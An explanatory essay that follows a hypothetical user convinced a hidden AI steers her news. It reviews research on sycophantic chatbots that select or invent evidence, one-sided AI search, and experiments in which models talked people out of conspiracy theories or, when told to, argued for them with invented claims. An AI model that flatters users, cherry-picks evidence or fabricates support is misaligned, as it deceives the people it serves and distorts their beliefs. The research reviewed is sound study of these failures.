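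If the assistant continues in the same style after the change, its sentences may look like the earlier ones, but Mara now takes them as agreement and new information. It can instead tell her that it made up Lantern's name and the memo while they were working on the second chapter. This is much better evidence than a denial that hidden systems exist, because she can scroll up and find where it did.

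She may not be able to do that if she has opened a new chat. A product that keeps notes between conversations might have stored the name without recording that it came from a novel. The assistant would then see only a user who says that something called Lantern is watching her. The assistant should ask where she first came across the name before saying anything else about it.

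## Finding sources for a conclusion already drawn

An assistant can strengthen Mara's story without agreeing with it or inventing anything. Suppose she asks for "documents proving" the steering claim, and the assistant replies with links to ten real documents, each accurately summarized. Mara may still end up further from the truth, because she can't see what the assistant left out.

### A model of selective truth

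Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A user talks to a chatbot about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. She starts out undecided, at 50 percent for each. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure of an answer, she voices it 70 percent of the time.
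2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of data. Each independently favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false answer with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of data to the user.
4. The user updates her belief, multiplying her odds by the likelihood ratio of what she has heard.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces of data at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced. In one version of the model it may invent data, and in another it must choose between the two true pieces. Neither version is set up to lead the user to a particular answer. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100%. They first assumed that the user knows nothing about sycophancy and treats each report as a random pick.

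Suppose the user states the false answer. An impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40 percent of the time. A truthful sycophant has two pieces of evidence and gives her support for the false answer whenever at least one piece favours it. Both pieces favour the true answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the sycophant gives her support for the false answer 64 percent of the time.

A datum that favours the false answer is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as probable if that answer is correct, so each one multiplies her odds on it by 1.5. Each datum on the other side divides them by the same amount. In ten rounds, an impartial chatbot moves her towards the false answer about four times and away from it about six times. If she voices the false answer in all ten, a truthful sycophant moves her towards it 6.4 times on average and away from it 3.6 times. Her belief then drifts towards the false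 answer, although everything she hears is true. Once she has heard 12 more data for the false answer than against it, her odds on it have risen by a factor of 1.5¹², or about 130, and a belief that started at 50 percent has reached 99.2 percent.

In the model, she sometimes voices the true answer, and the truthful sycophant then supports the false one only 16 percent of the time. While she is undecided, it supports the false answer 40 percent of the time on average, the same as an impartial chatbot. The selection starts to hurt her when she leans towards the false answer, and once she is more than about 71 percent confident in it, the average round makes her more confident still. Three more reports for the false answer than for the true one are enough to raise her confidence in it from 50 percent to 77.

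Someone who asks for proof every time loses this protection, because she voices the same opinion in every round. Even if she started at 2 percent confidence, 21 net reports would take her past 99 percent, and a truthful sycophant would supply them in only about 75 rounds on average.

### What the simulations showed

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted those in which the user at some point became at least 99 percent confident in the false answer.

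| Chatbot | User who doesn't know about sycophancy | User who suspects sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| May invent data | The rate rises with sycophancy and reaches 50% when every reply is sycophantic | The rate is much lower. It exceeds the impartial chatbot's when 10–50% of replies are sycophantic, then declines |
| Must tell the truth | The rate is lower than with invention but still rises with sycophancy | The rate is lower than for the unaware user but rises with sycophancy, clearly so from 20% of replies |

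In the model, an impartial chatbot misleads fewer than 1 percent of users, through unlucky runs of data. A truthful chatbot that selects which data to show in every round misleads about 15 percent. A chatbot that invents data in every round misleads half, because the real data no longer matter and the user becomes certain of whichever answer she happened to favour early on.

The user who suspects sycophancy estimates both the answer to the question and how sycophantic the chatbot is. This helps her a great deal, but a chatbot that selected truthful support for her view misled her more than one that invented it. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect. A chatbot that invents support in every round never disagrees with her, so she soon notices the sycophancy. A truthful sycophant supports the false answer 64 percent of the time when she voices it and the true answer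 84 percent of the time, compared with 40 and 60 percent for an impartial chatbot. She needs a long conversation to tell the truthful sycophant from the impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues compare the effect on informed users with a result in economics that a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. But this effect is small. If a user's picture of the chatbot is correct, probability theory limits the share of conversations that can take her from 50 percent to 99 percent confidence in a falsehood to about one in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The large effects in the model come from users who mistake selected evidence for a random sample. Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates still matter with so many users, and quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million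 people.

### How far the model fits Mara

The model leaves out a lot. Its question has two answers, while Mara's steering claim is too vague to have a clear opposite. Its user has no other sources, whereas Mara can talk to her sister or read a newspaper, which ought to protect her unless she has decided to distrust them. Chandra and colleagues also say they set the numbers arbitrarily, and report that a higher initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates but leaves the pattern the same. If the user started with a 2 percent belief in the false answer and voiced opinions in proportion to her belief, she would seldom mention that answer and would almost never spiral. The model is therefore better at describing how a leaning can harden than where it came from.

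In another respect the model is too optimistic. Its chatbot has only two pieces of data to choose from, while an assistant with a search engine has millions of pages. Suppose the assistant looks through some number of documents, each as weakly informative as the data in the model, and gives Mara one that supports her claim if it can find one:

| Documents examined | Chance of finding support if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio of finding support |
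|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 84% | 64% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 92.2% | 1.07 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.4% | 1.006 |

When the assistant searches ten documents, finding one that supports the claim is almost no evidence for it, because the assistant would nearly always find at least one even if the claim were false. Finding none would be strong evidence against the claim and would divide its odds by about 58. A one-sided search is therefore informative mostly when it finds no support, and Mara can't tell from a list of links how close the search came to finding none.

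A strong document is still good evidence no matter how the assistant found it. For example, an incident report that would almost certainly not exist unless a model had escaped is good evidence of an escape.

### What people type into the box

People can produce a selection like this without a sycophant's help. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with 9,906 participants. When people were asked to write a search about a topic such as caffeine or nuclear energy, their wording tended to favour what they already believed, with modest correlations between 0.13 and 0.34. In one study, people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of, and only 8 percent said they had worded their search to confirm a belief. Most were apparently looking for information and biased the search unintentionally.

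Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned participants to run opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, participants' beliefs differed in the direction of their assigned search. The same happened with ChatGPT, even though its answers included the other side. In a laboratory study, 52 percent of students who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for its risks.

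Telling people to search again didn't help, although that study had only 130 participants. Asking them beforehand to imagine what the opposite search would have shown roughly halved the difference in beliefs. Broader search results worked better, and participants found them just as useful and relevant. But people were willing to change their minds on most of these topics, and Leung and Urminsky expect less effect on strongly held views like Mara's.

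Checking a story can also backfire. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked people to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. In four experiments, searching made people about 20 percent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, and a fifth experiment found a larger effect. In one experiment, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6 percent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed it changed in the other direction. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, especially ones from less reputable sources, so the results aren't a reason to stop searching.

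The likely reason is that some searches use terms for which the relevant information is limited, missing or deeply problematic. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes these terms as data voids. Aslett and colleagues found a clear example in an article that warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. None of the participants' searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63 percent of those with both words did. In general, people who pasted in a false article's headline or address got at least one unreliable result 77 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for other searches. People whose results came only from very reliable sites were no more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched. But the results weren't assigned at random, so the people who got reliable ones may also have been better at judging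 news.

Not every study has found this. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic, then searched online, and rated the videos as less credible afterwards. Plenty of reliable material about COVID-19 was available by then, which may explain the difference, but Aslett and colleagues found the usual effect for false articles about it in June 2020.

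Hidden-AI narratives are especially likely to lead into data voids because they tend to develop a private vocabulary. Few people other than believers and perhaps some journalists have written about "Mirrorthread" or spiral personas. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes people who deliberately built an "ecology" of pages around new terms to draw others in. Users who post seeds and spores may not intend this, but a curious person who searches for their terms will find much the same thing. Chatbots with search tools have this weakness too. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study, found that a shortage of credible pages could explain why chatbots cited Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. It found little evidence that Russian actors had manipulated the models. Before an assistant searches on Mara's behalf, it should translate her terms into ordinary ones, such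 as "personalised headlines".

### Research tools and loaded questions

Many assistants now offer "deep research", in which the model runs searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested these tools and ordinary AI search engines on 168 debate questions with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They called an answer one-sided if it didn't contain statements both for and against the slant, a low bar for balance. The deep-research tools gave one-sided answers to between 54.7 and 94.8 percent of the questions.

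The tool with the lowest figure, GPT-5's deep research, also had the best citations. About 79 percent of them supported the statement they were attached to, and every source it listed appeared in the text. But when Narayanan Venkit and colleagues framed the same debate in opposite ways, it sided with each framing in turn. A reader could check all its citations without noticing this. These results date from August 2025 and newer tools may do better, but *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) still found that models' answers shifted strongly when users explicitly asked them to support or challenge a claim, as a request for "documents proving" it does, and more weakly when users only hinted at an opinion.

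Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied where such searches go wrong. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events so the models could not already know the answers. Then they had an imaginary user suggest a wrong answer, admit to being unsure and ask the model to check. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points, mainly because it was much less likely to retrieve documents that contradicted the user. This may be partly because a search that includes the suggested name matches documents containing that name. MiniMax M2.5 usually found and opened the contradicting documents but often gave the wrong answer anyway. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy, so assistants can avoid this problem.

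An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised the accuracy of one model by 30 points and another by 23. MiniMax became 10.5 points less accurate with the instruction, even though it opened contrary documents more often. *DRNoise* (2026) reports a similar failure in deep-research agents, which sometimes adopted the conclusion of a single misleading document after retrieving decisive evidence against it. Developers therefore have to test whether such instructions improve the model's answers, not just whether they change which documents it opens.

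Repetition can also pass for confirmation when a model uses search tools. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight reworded copies of a false claim to a large collection of Wikipedia passages and left the original evidence in place. The copies overturned 58 to 73 percent of the models' previously correct answers. When the models they examined most closely retrieved the original evidence, eight copies misled them no more often than one. Most of the errors arose because the copies filled the top results and the model stopped searching too early. Yang and colleagues tested fairly small open models, but ten blog posts that all derive from one screenshot could fool a person in the same way.

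The order of the results also matters. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixed a pool of documents in advance, scored each from −1 to 1 according to the side it favoured, and showed a research agent the same pool with either the supporting or the opposing documents first. The average score of the first two documents the agent read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. A report on either pair could cite its sources perfectly, so a reader would need to know what else the agent could have read to judge whether the report is representative.

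### Three ways to answer Mara

If the assistant does as Mara asks, it can produce an impressive list, which might include Facebook's 2012 experiment on news feeds, technical papers about personalised recommendations, companies' own reports of models that acted outside their tests, and forum posts by people who report receiving signals of their own. Apart from some of the posts, all of this may be accurate, but none of it makes it much more likely that Mara's feed contains a personal message. She could still easily take the length of the list as strong support.

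A balanced list, with five documents on each side, would at least show Mara that another explanation exists, and Leung and Urminsky's results suggest that some people would respond to it. But equal space can misrepresent the evidence, because it discards the proportion of documents on each side. Suppose 100 independent documents bear on a false claim in the proportions of Chandra and colleagues' model, with 40 for it and 60 against. Ten from each side would cancel out and leave the reader's belief unchanged. A random 20 would contain about eight for and 12 against, which would divide her odds that the claim is true by about five.

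Giving both sides equal space is even worse for the steering claim, because there may be no good document that supports it. The assistant would have to fill that half of the list with weak material, and Mara might conclude that experts are divided. For the claim that laboratories have stronger unreleased models, equal space would instead create too much doubt. OpenAI has itself described such a model, so searching for five doubters would make a settled matter look open.

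It is better to give each side space in proportion to the strength of its evidence, not the number of pages supporting it. Eight copies of one claim count once, and a single log can be stronger evidence than a hundred opinions. Xiao and colleagues weight every document in their pool equally but call this only a convention. The assistant can misjudge strength, so it should explain its reasons briefly enough that Mara can argue with them. Broader search results can also mislead. Leung and Urminsky measured whether people changed their beliefs, not whether the new beliefs were more accurate, and they warn that broadening a search can add misinformation where a lot of it is in circulation.

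The remaining option is for Mara and the assistant to agree on the search before either sees a result. They would first need a claim that documents could help confirm or refute, for example that somebody wrote this morning's headline in response to what she typed last night. They could search for the exact headline, its publication time and archived copies, and separately for what the platform says about how it uses her chats. None of the searches would include the word "Lantern". They would also agree on what would count against the claim, such as a copy of the headline from before the chat.

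Suppose they find a copy from the previous afternoon. Her phrase then can't be the source of the headline, and she has already agreed that this matters. She may answer that the intelligence chose an existing headline for her, which is a different claim and needs its own test. She may also say that it foresaw what she would type. The assistant can then point out, without accusing her of anything, that she didn't mention foresight when they decided what would count as evidence. If they find instead that the platform uses her chats to choose stories, she has learned something true and unwelcome about the platform, and it would explain the headline without any hidden intelligence.

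A search with agreed terms might also find nothing, and the assistant shouldn't treat that as strong evidence that the system doesn't exist. If a real system had only a 10 percent chance of leaving a document that the search could find, an empty search would lower a 2 percent probability to 1.8 percent. Agreeing on terms also doesn't guarantee a good search, because the terms may be poor and the search engine still determines the order of the results. The assistant should therefore show Mara every search it ran, including those that returned nothing useful.

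### When a one-sided search is fair

People often have good reasons to want sources for only one side. A lawyer prepares a client's case knowing that the other party has a lawyer too, and a student may have to defend a position in a debate. Mara could ask for anything that would make her thriller more plausible. Someone who has read a company's denials for years may reasonably want to see the best case against it. In each case, the person knows the selection is one-sided and can hear the other side elsewhere.

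A one-sided search is also right when one good example would settle the question. If Mara asks for documents showing that an AI model has ever broken into a real system during a test, the assistant should look only for those. Anthropic's report is enough, and tests in which nothing happened would not weaken it. Her steering claim is that a particular cause produced a particular headline, so examples from elsewhere cannot settle it.

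The assistant doesn't have to refuse Mara's original request either. It can give her the documents and tell her that it looked only for support, that it would have found most of them even if she were wrong, and that none of them describes a message to an individual reader. It can also name the strongest document and explain how much it supports her conclusion. If she then asks what a search for opposing evidence would have found, the assistant should run that search as thoroughly as the first.

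## What counterevidence from an AI does to conspiracy beliefs

Searching for opposing evidence helps Mara only if that evidence can change her mind. If her belief is self-sealing in the strong sense, she will explain away every document. Many psychologists have expected conspiracy believers to do roughly this, theorizing that such beliefs meet needs for certainty, control or uniqueness that facts don't satisfy. Since 2024, researchers have tested that expectation by having an AI argue with believers.

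### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults online to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each account into a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated their statement 50 or above stayed in the study. Some of them then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with the model, which was given their reasons and instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The others talked to it about something unrelated, and everyone rated their statement again.

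In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who didn't, and in the second the difference was 12.3 points. The reduction was about 20 percent of the starting level, and the researchers found no significant rebound when they contacted participants from the first experiment ten days and two months later. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the claims checked as true and the rest as misleading, so the model's arguments seem to have been honest.

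*Science*, which published the paper, issued a warning about it in June 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explained that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. The corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, appeared in September. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20 percent. The more exact figures above come from the original version and may change a little. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

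### Removing one ingredient at a time

These experiments didn't show why the conversations worked. People might have responded to the facts, deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or enjoyed talking to something polite and patient. To find out, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the original conversation and compared it with versions that each lacked or changed one feature. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and the second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

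| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies as short as it can | 13.8 |
| Participants hear that this is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants hear that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The rated statement omits the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
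| Participants rate their belief before giving details of their evidence | 10.3 |
| The AI must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning clearly did worse than the standard conversation. In it, the AI still said the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 percent of its first messages, it acknowledged the participant's emotions and asked them to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Some of the 3.8-point drop may be ordinary drift, because the first experiment had no control group and ratings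 in the second experiment's control group fell by 1.4 points.

When instructed only to inform, the AI made much less effort to build rapport, yet people changed their minds about as much. Costello and colleagues asked those whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them, and most credited facts and logic. An assistant has good reasons to be kind to Mara, but these results suggest that kindness without evidence would do little to change her beliefs.

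### What the null results can exclude

When an experiment finds no clear difference between two versions, either there is none or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. In the first experiment, each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, and could easily have missed a smaller difference.

In one version of the experiment, people knew that the AI would try to change their minds. The best estimate is that this knowledge reduced the effect by 1.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. The experiment therefore makes it very unlikely that disclosure eliminates the effect, but disclosure could still remove a third of it. Costello and colleagues calculated at least a 97 percent probability that each version containing evidence kept half or more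 of the standard effect. These results are fairly encouraging for an assistant that wants to be open with Mara about what it is doing.

The single message also reduced belief, with an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect. The interval runs from 58 to 101 percent, so the back-and-forth may add a lot or nothing.

The researchers also didn't remove features in combination. If apparent neutrality and a friendly tone each make people willing to listen, removing either one might make no difference, while removing both would. The version without evidence, by contrast, lost specific facts, citations and reasoning all at once, so its result shows that something among them matters but not which part. The appeals to feeling that replaced them may also have put some people off.

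### How open the believers were

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that conspiracy believers in general are closed to evidence. Even the fifth of participants who believed most strongly became less confident on average. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found something similar among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Belief fell most among the strongest believers, although people who start near the top of a scale also have the most room to fall.

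But participants did not usually abandon their theories. Average belief in the second experiment fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If one person made the same shift, and we treat the ratings as probabilities, that person's odds on the theory would fall from about 4.1:1 to 1.9:1. They would have treated the conversation as evidence about 2.1 times as probable if the theory were false as if it were true. That is roughly as strong as the cryptic teaser that doubled the odds of a secret AGI. The evidence against a faked Moon landing is enormously stronger, so a believer in that theory who moved this far would be responding to evidence, but not nearly enough.

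The averages also obscure the people whose beliefs didn't change. In the second experiment, 23 percent of those who started the standard conversation above the midpoint ended below it. In the first experiment, excluding the version without evidence, 474 of the 1,058 people who explained their reaction to the AI (45 percent) had not lowered their rating at all. Some of them may hold strongly self-sealing beliefs, but one unsuccessful conversation can't show this. Many of their complaints were about shallow arguments or too little evidence, which a better reply might have fixed, while others thought the AI was biased.

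So the group looks self-sealing only in the weak sense, though its members vary a good deal. *Just the Facts* suggests that many conspiracy beliefs survive because believers rarely encounter counterevidence that addresses their own reasons. This is plausible for someone like Mara, who has discussed her theory for months with an assistant that tends to agree. But people's beliefs shifted about as much whether or not they had heard counterarguments before, so the quality of the arguments probably matters more than the number.

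### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

If an AI can change people's minds with facts, it may also be able to change them with convincing falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75. An AI then argued for or against it. In most of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

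The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, so arguing for the truth gave no clear advantage on average.

The averages came from different patterns of change. Arguing for a theory tended to produce many small increases in belief, as if people had decided there might be something in it. Arguing against it produced more big changes. Of the people who heard the case against, 16 percent moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case in favour. This may mean that true arguments are better at settling a question. Part of the difference may also come from the scale, because participants started at 55 on average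 and so had slightly more room to move down than up.

Later experiments tried models with their normal safeguards, and one added an instruction to use only accurate arguments:

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief, in points | Conversations in which it tried | Its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
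| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made hardly any difference. GPT-5.2 mostly didn't follow its instructions and argued against the theory, so people believed it less afterwards. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the table is best read as evidence that developers can build an assistant that resists such instructions and that several had not done so.

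The instruction to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the increase in belief, partly because GPT-4o sometimes began to set out the facts and then argued against the theory. The instruction did not significantly affect how well the model lowered belief. But when GPT-4o did argue for a theory under this instruction, it still achieved 64 percent of the standard model's effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Selected truths misled real people here, as they had misled Chandra and colleagues' simulated users.

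This limits what *Just the Facts* can show. People responded to specific, relevant claims, but they couldn't check those claims during a short conversation, and false ones persuaded them too. If Mara changes her mind after talking to an assistant, that doesn't show the assistant was right. An outsider would have to check what it told her to find that out.

In the first two experiments, participants also rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the AI that argued for the conspiracy. But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the AI that argued against the conspiracy received higher ratings and more trust. It is therefore unclear whether misleading people gives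 an AI a lasting advantage in how they see it.

Correction worked well. After the first experiment's AI had argued for a theory, participants read that it had probably given them false information. They then talked to a new copy of a model, which had the whole transcript and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately, before people had told friends about the theory or acted on it. It also combined rebuttals with an admission from the researchers. Someone who has spent three months with an agreeable chatbot may be much harder to correct.

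### Theories about events that are still unfolding

Most of these conversations concerned old theories, for which a model can draw on decades of rebuttals, whereas a suspected incident at an AI laboratory may be a week old. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of two attacks: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 believers, and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042. Some participants discussed their suspicions with a Gemini model that tried to reduce them. Others either read a list of 15 facts about the event or discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions.

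Compared with the talk about pets, the conversation lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. In both, it also lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts did. These effects are smaller than those for older theories, but surprisingly large given how little was known. In the Trump experiment, the model relied less on evidence and more on pointing out how much was still unknown, asking questions and recommending credible sources. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* also found weaker conviction among believers after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on the uncertainties in their theories.

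One conversation with the AI probably doesn't make people much more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory, though the results are mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with attempting to kill him. People who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second. That follow-up included 270 of the original believers, and the researchers had not preregistered the analysis. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment, which was larger and preregistered, found no effect on suspicions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, with an estimated difference of 0.5 points. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Costello, Rabb and colleagues adjusted for which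 participants had returned. A further correlational analysis suggested that people carried over 12 to 19 percent of their initial change.

In 34 conversations about Kirk, the model firmly denied that anyone had murdered him, probably because he died after it was trained. The error had little effect on the results, but a similar denial of a real AI incident could make a user lose trust in an assistant.

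Reducing suspicion can also mislead people when the facts are not yet in. In early September 2026, an assistant could have used the same method to talk someone out of the correct suspicion that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved, by saying truthfully that nobody had produced evidence and that people should wait. It would still have been reasonable for someone who was 90 percent sure because of a rumour to become less sure. But a fall in belief is an improvement only if the person was too confident to begin with, and the experiments measured the fall, not whether people ended up with the right amount of confidence.

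### Whether the results apply to Mara

None of these experiments was designed to test beliefs about AI systems. In some, participants could name almost any theory, so a few may have chosen one about AI, but we can't tell from the results how those people responded. The closest evidence is about how much people trust the AI they are talking to.

Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants and found that belief fell about 2.1 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Among people with fairly low trust, it still fell by 10.7 points. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found similar reductions when people thought they were talking to a human expert instead of an AI. The reductions therefore seem to come mostly from the arguments, whoever appears to be making them.

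The experiments asked people whether they generally trusted technologies like ChatGPT. Someone can answer no and still see no reason why GPT-4 would lie about the Moon landing. But Mara's steering claim is that a hidden intelligence works through the assistant, so if she is right, she should expect the assistant to mislead her.

Suppose she is 80 percent sure of the steering claim, and a neutral source would report a certain fact 20 percent of the time if she is right and 80 percent of the time if she is wrong. Hearing the fact from that source should lower her belief to 50 percent. If she hears it from the assistant instead, she may think that a hidden intelligence would make the assistant report it 80 percent of the time to reassure her. The report is then equally likely whether or not she is right, so she stays at 80 percent. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant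 would report honestly even with the intelligence present, her belief falls to about 71 percent.

Mara does not break any rule of probability by discounting the report, though her initial 80 percent may be unjustified. The same facts could therefore affect her much less than they affected participants in the experiments, unless she can check them without relying on the assistant. For example, she can check when a newspaper published a headline, but she can't check an assurance about what runs on the company's servers.

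There is some evidence that people judge an automated fact-checker by what they already believe. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) found that people's earlier beliefs were related to how reliable they thought a fact-checker was after it had corrected them, especially if they had heard that it was not very accurate. This didn't require anyone to think the fact-checker was part of a plot, so the tendency could be stronger in Mara.

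Counterevidence would probably also affect her three claims differently. It shouldn't change her belief in the stronger-model claim, which is true. The escape claim resembles the unfolding events, because there may be few facts yet and some may be secret. The steering claim is so general that specific facts against it are hard to find, and specific facts were a large part of what the AI supplied in *Just the Facts*.

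The participants also differed from Mara in other ways. They were paid volunteers, or at least members of online survey panels, who had agreed to finish a questionnaire. Even so, 32 people left the Trump experiment during or after the conversation about their theory, compared with three in the group that talked about pets. The effect remained when the researchers counted those who left as unmoved. But Mara can close the chat whenever she likes, and if an assistant contradicts her, she may switch to one that doesn't.

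The assistant would also have to keep disagreeing for much longer than eight minutes. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes tests of seven models in which a user kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed the falsehood in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it. If Mara's assistant agreed with her even once before returning to disagreement, she could take that as an accidental admission of the truth.

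In the experiments, the AI also disagreed from its first message. Mara's assistant may have spent months agreeing with her, so when it presents counterevidence, she can reasonably ask why it said the opposite last week.

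## Persuasion and the user's autonomy

Mara might also ask what right the assistant has to change her mind. She is an adult, she didn't ask for its opinion, and her beliefs about her news feed are largely her own business. The persuasion experiments measured how much an AI can lower someone's confidence in a theory, not whether it should try.

### What epistemic autonomy is

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability and right to form beliefs by assessing reasons for themselves. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson distinguishes autonomy as a right to inquire without interference from autonomy as the virtue of inquiring well, which includes knowing when to rely on someone else. Mara could be entirely free from interference and still inquire badly.

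A person can be autonomous and still rely on help in forming beliefs. Matheson describes a Maverick who refuses to take anyone's word for anything, and who therefore knows little and makes mistakes that a friend would have caught. Matheson's Codependent relies on other people to answer every question, including whom to ask. Carter and Levy argue in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* that any autonomy worth having depends on other people and on tools. So Mara gives up no autonomy by consulting an assistant, though she may if she consults nothing else. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which suits her situation better than classifying her as either autonomous or not.

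Being left alone isn't enough for autonomy either. Matheson borrows the example of Harriet, who is happy to serve her husband because society has taught her that she is his inferior. Nobody is interfering with her now, and she has made this belief her own, but she doesn't hold it autonomously because of how she acquired it. Agreeing with her would make this worse. An assistant that has agreed with Mara for months has helped form her belief, so going quiet now doesn't return her to a judgment that was purely her own.

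The University of Oxford's research project page *Epistemic Autonomy* also acknowledges that thinking for ourselves sometimes leads us away from the truth. It suggests that deferring to others about facts is less troubling than deferring to them about values. Whether a headline existed before Mara's chat is a question of fact, but it is up to her how much of her life to spend on that question.

### Persuasion, manipulation and paternalism

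*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person room to reflect on them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists several manipulative tactics, including making people doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's.

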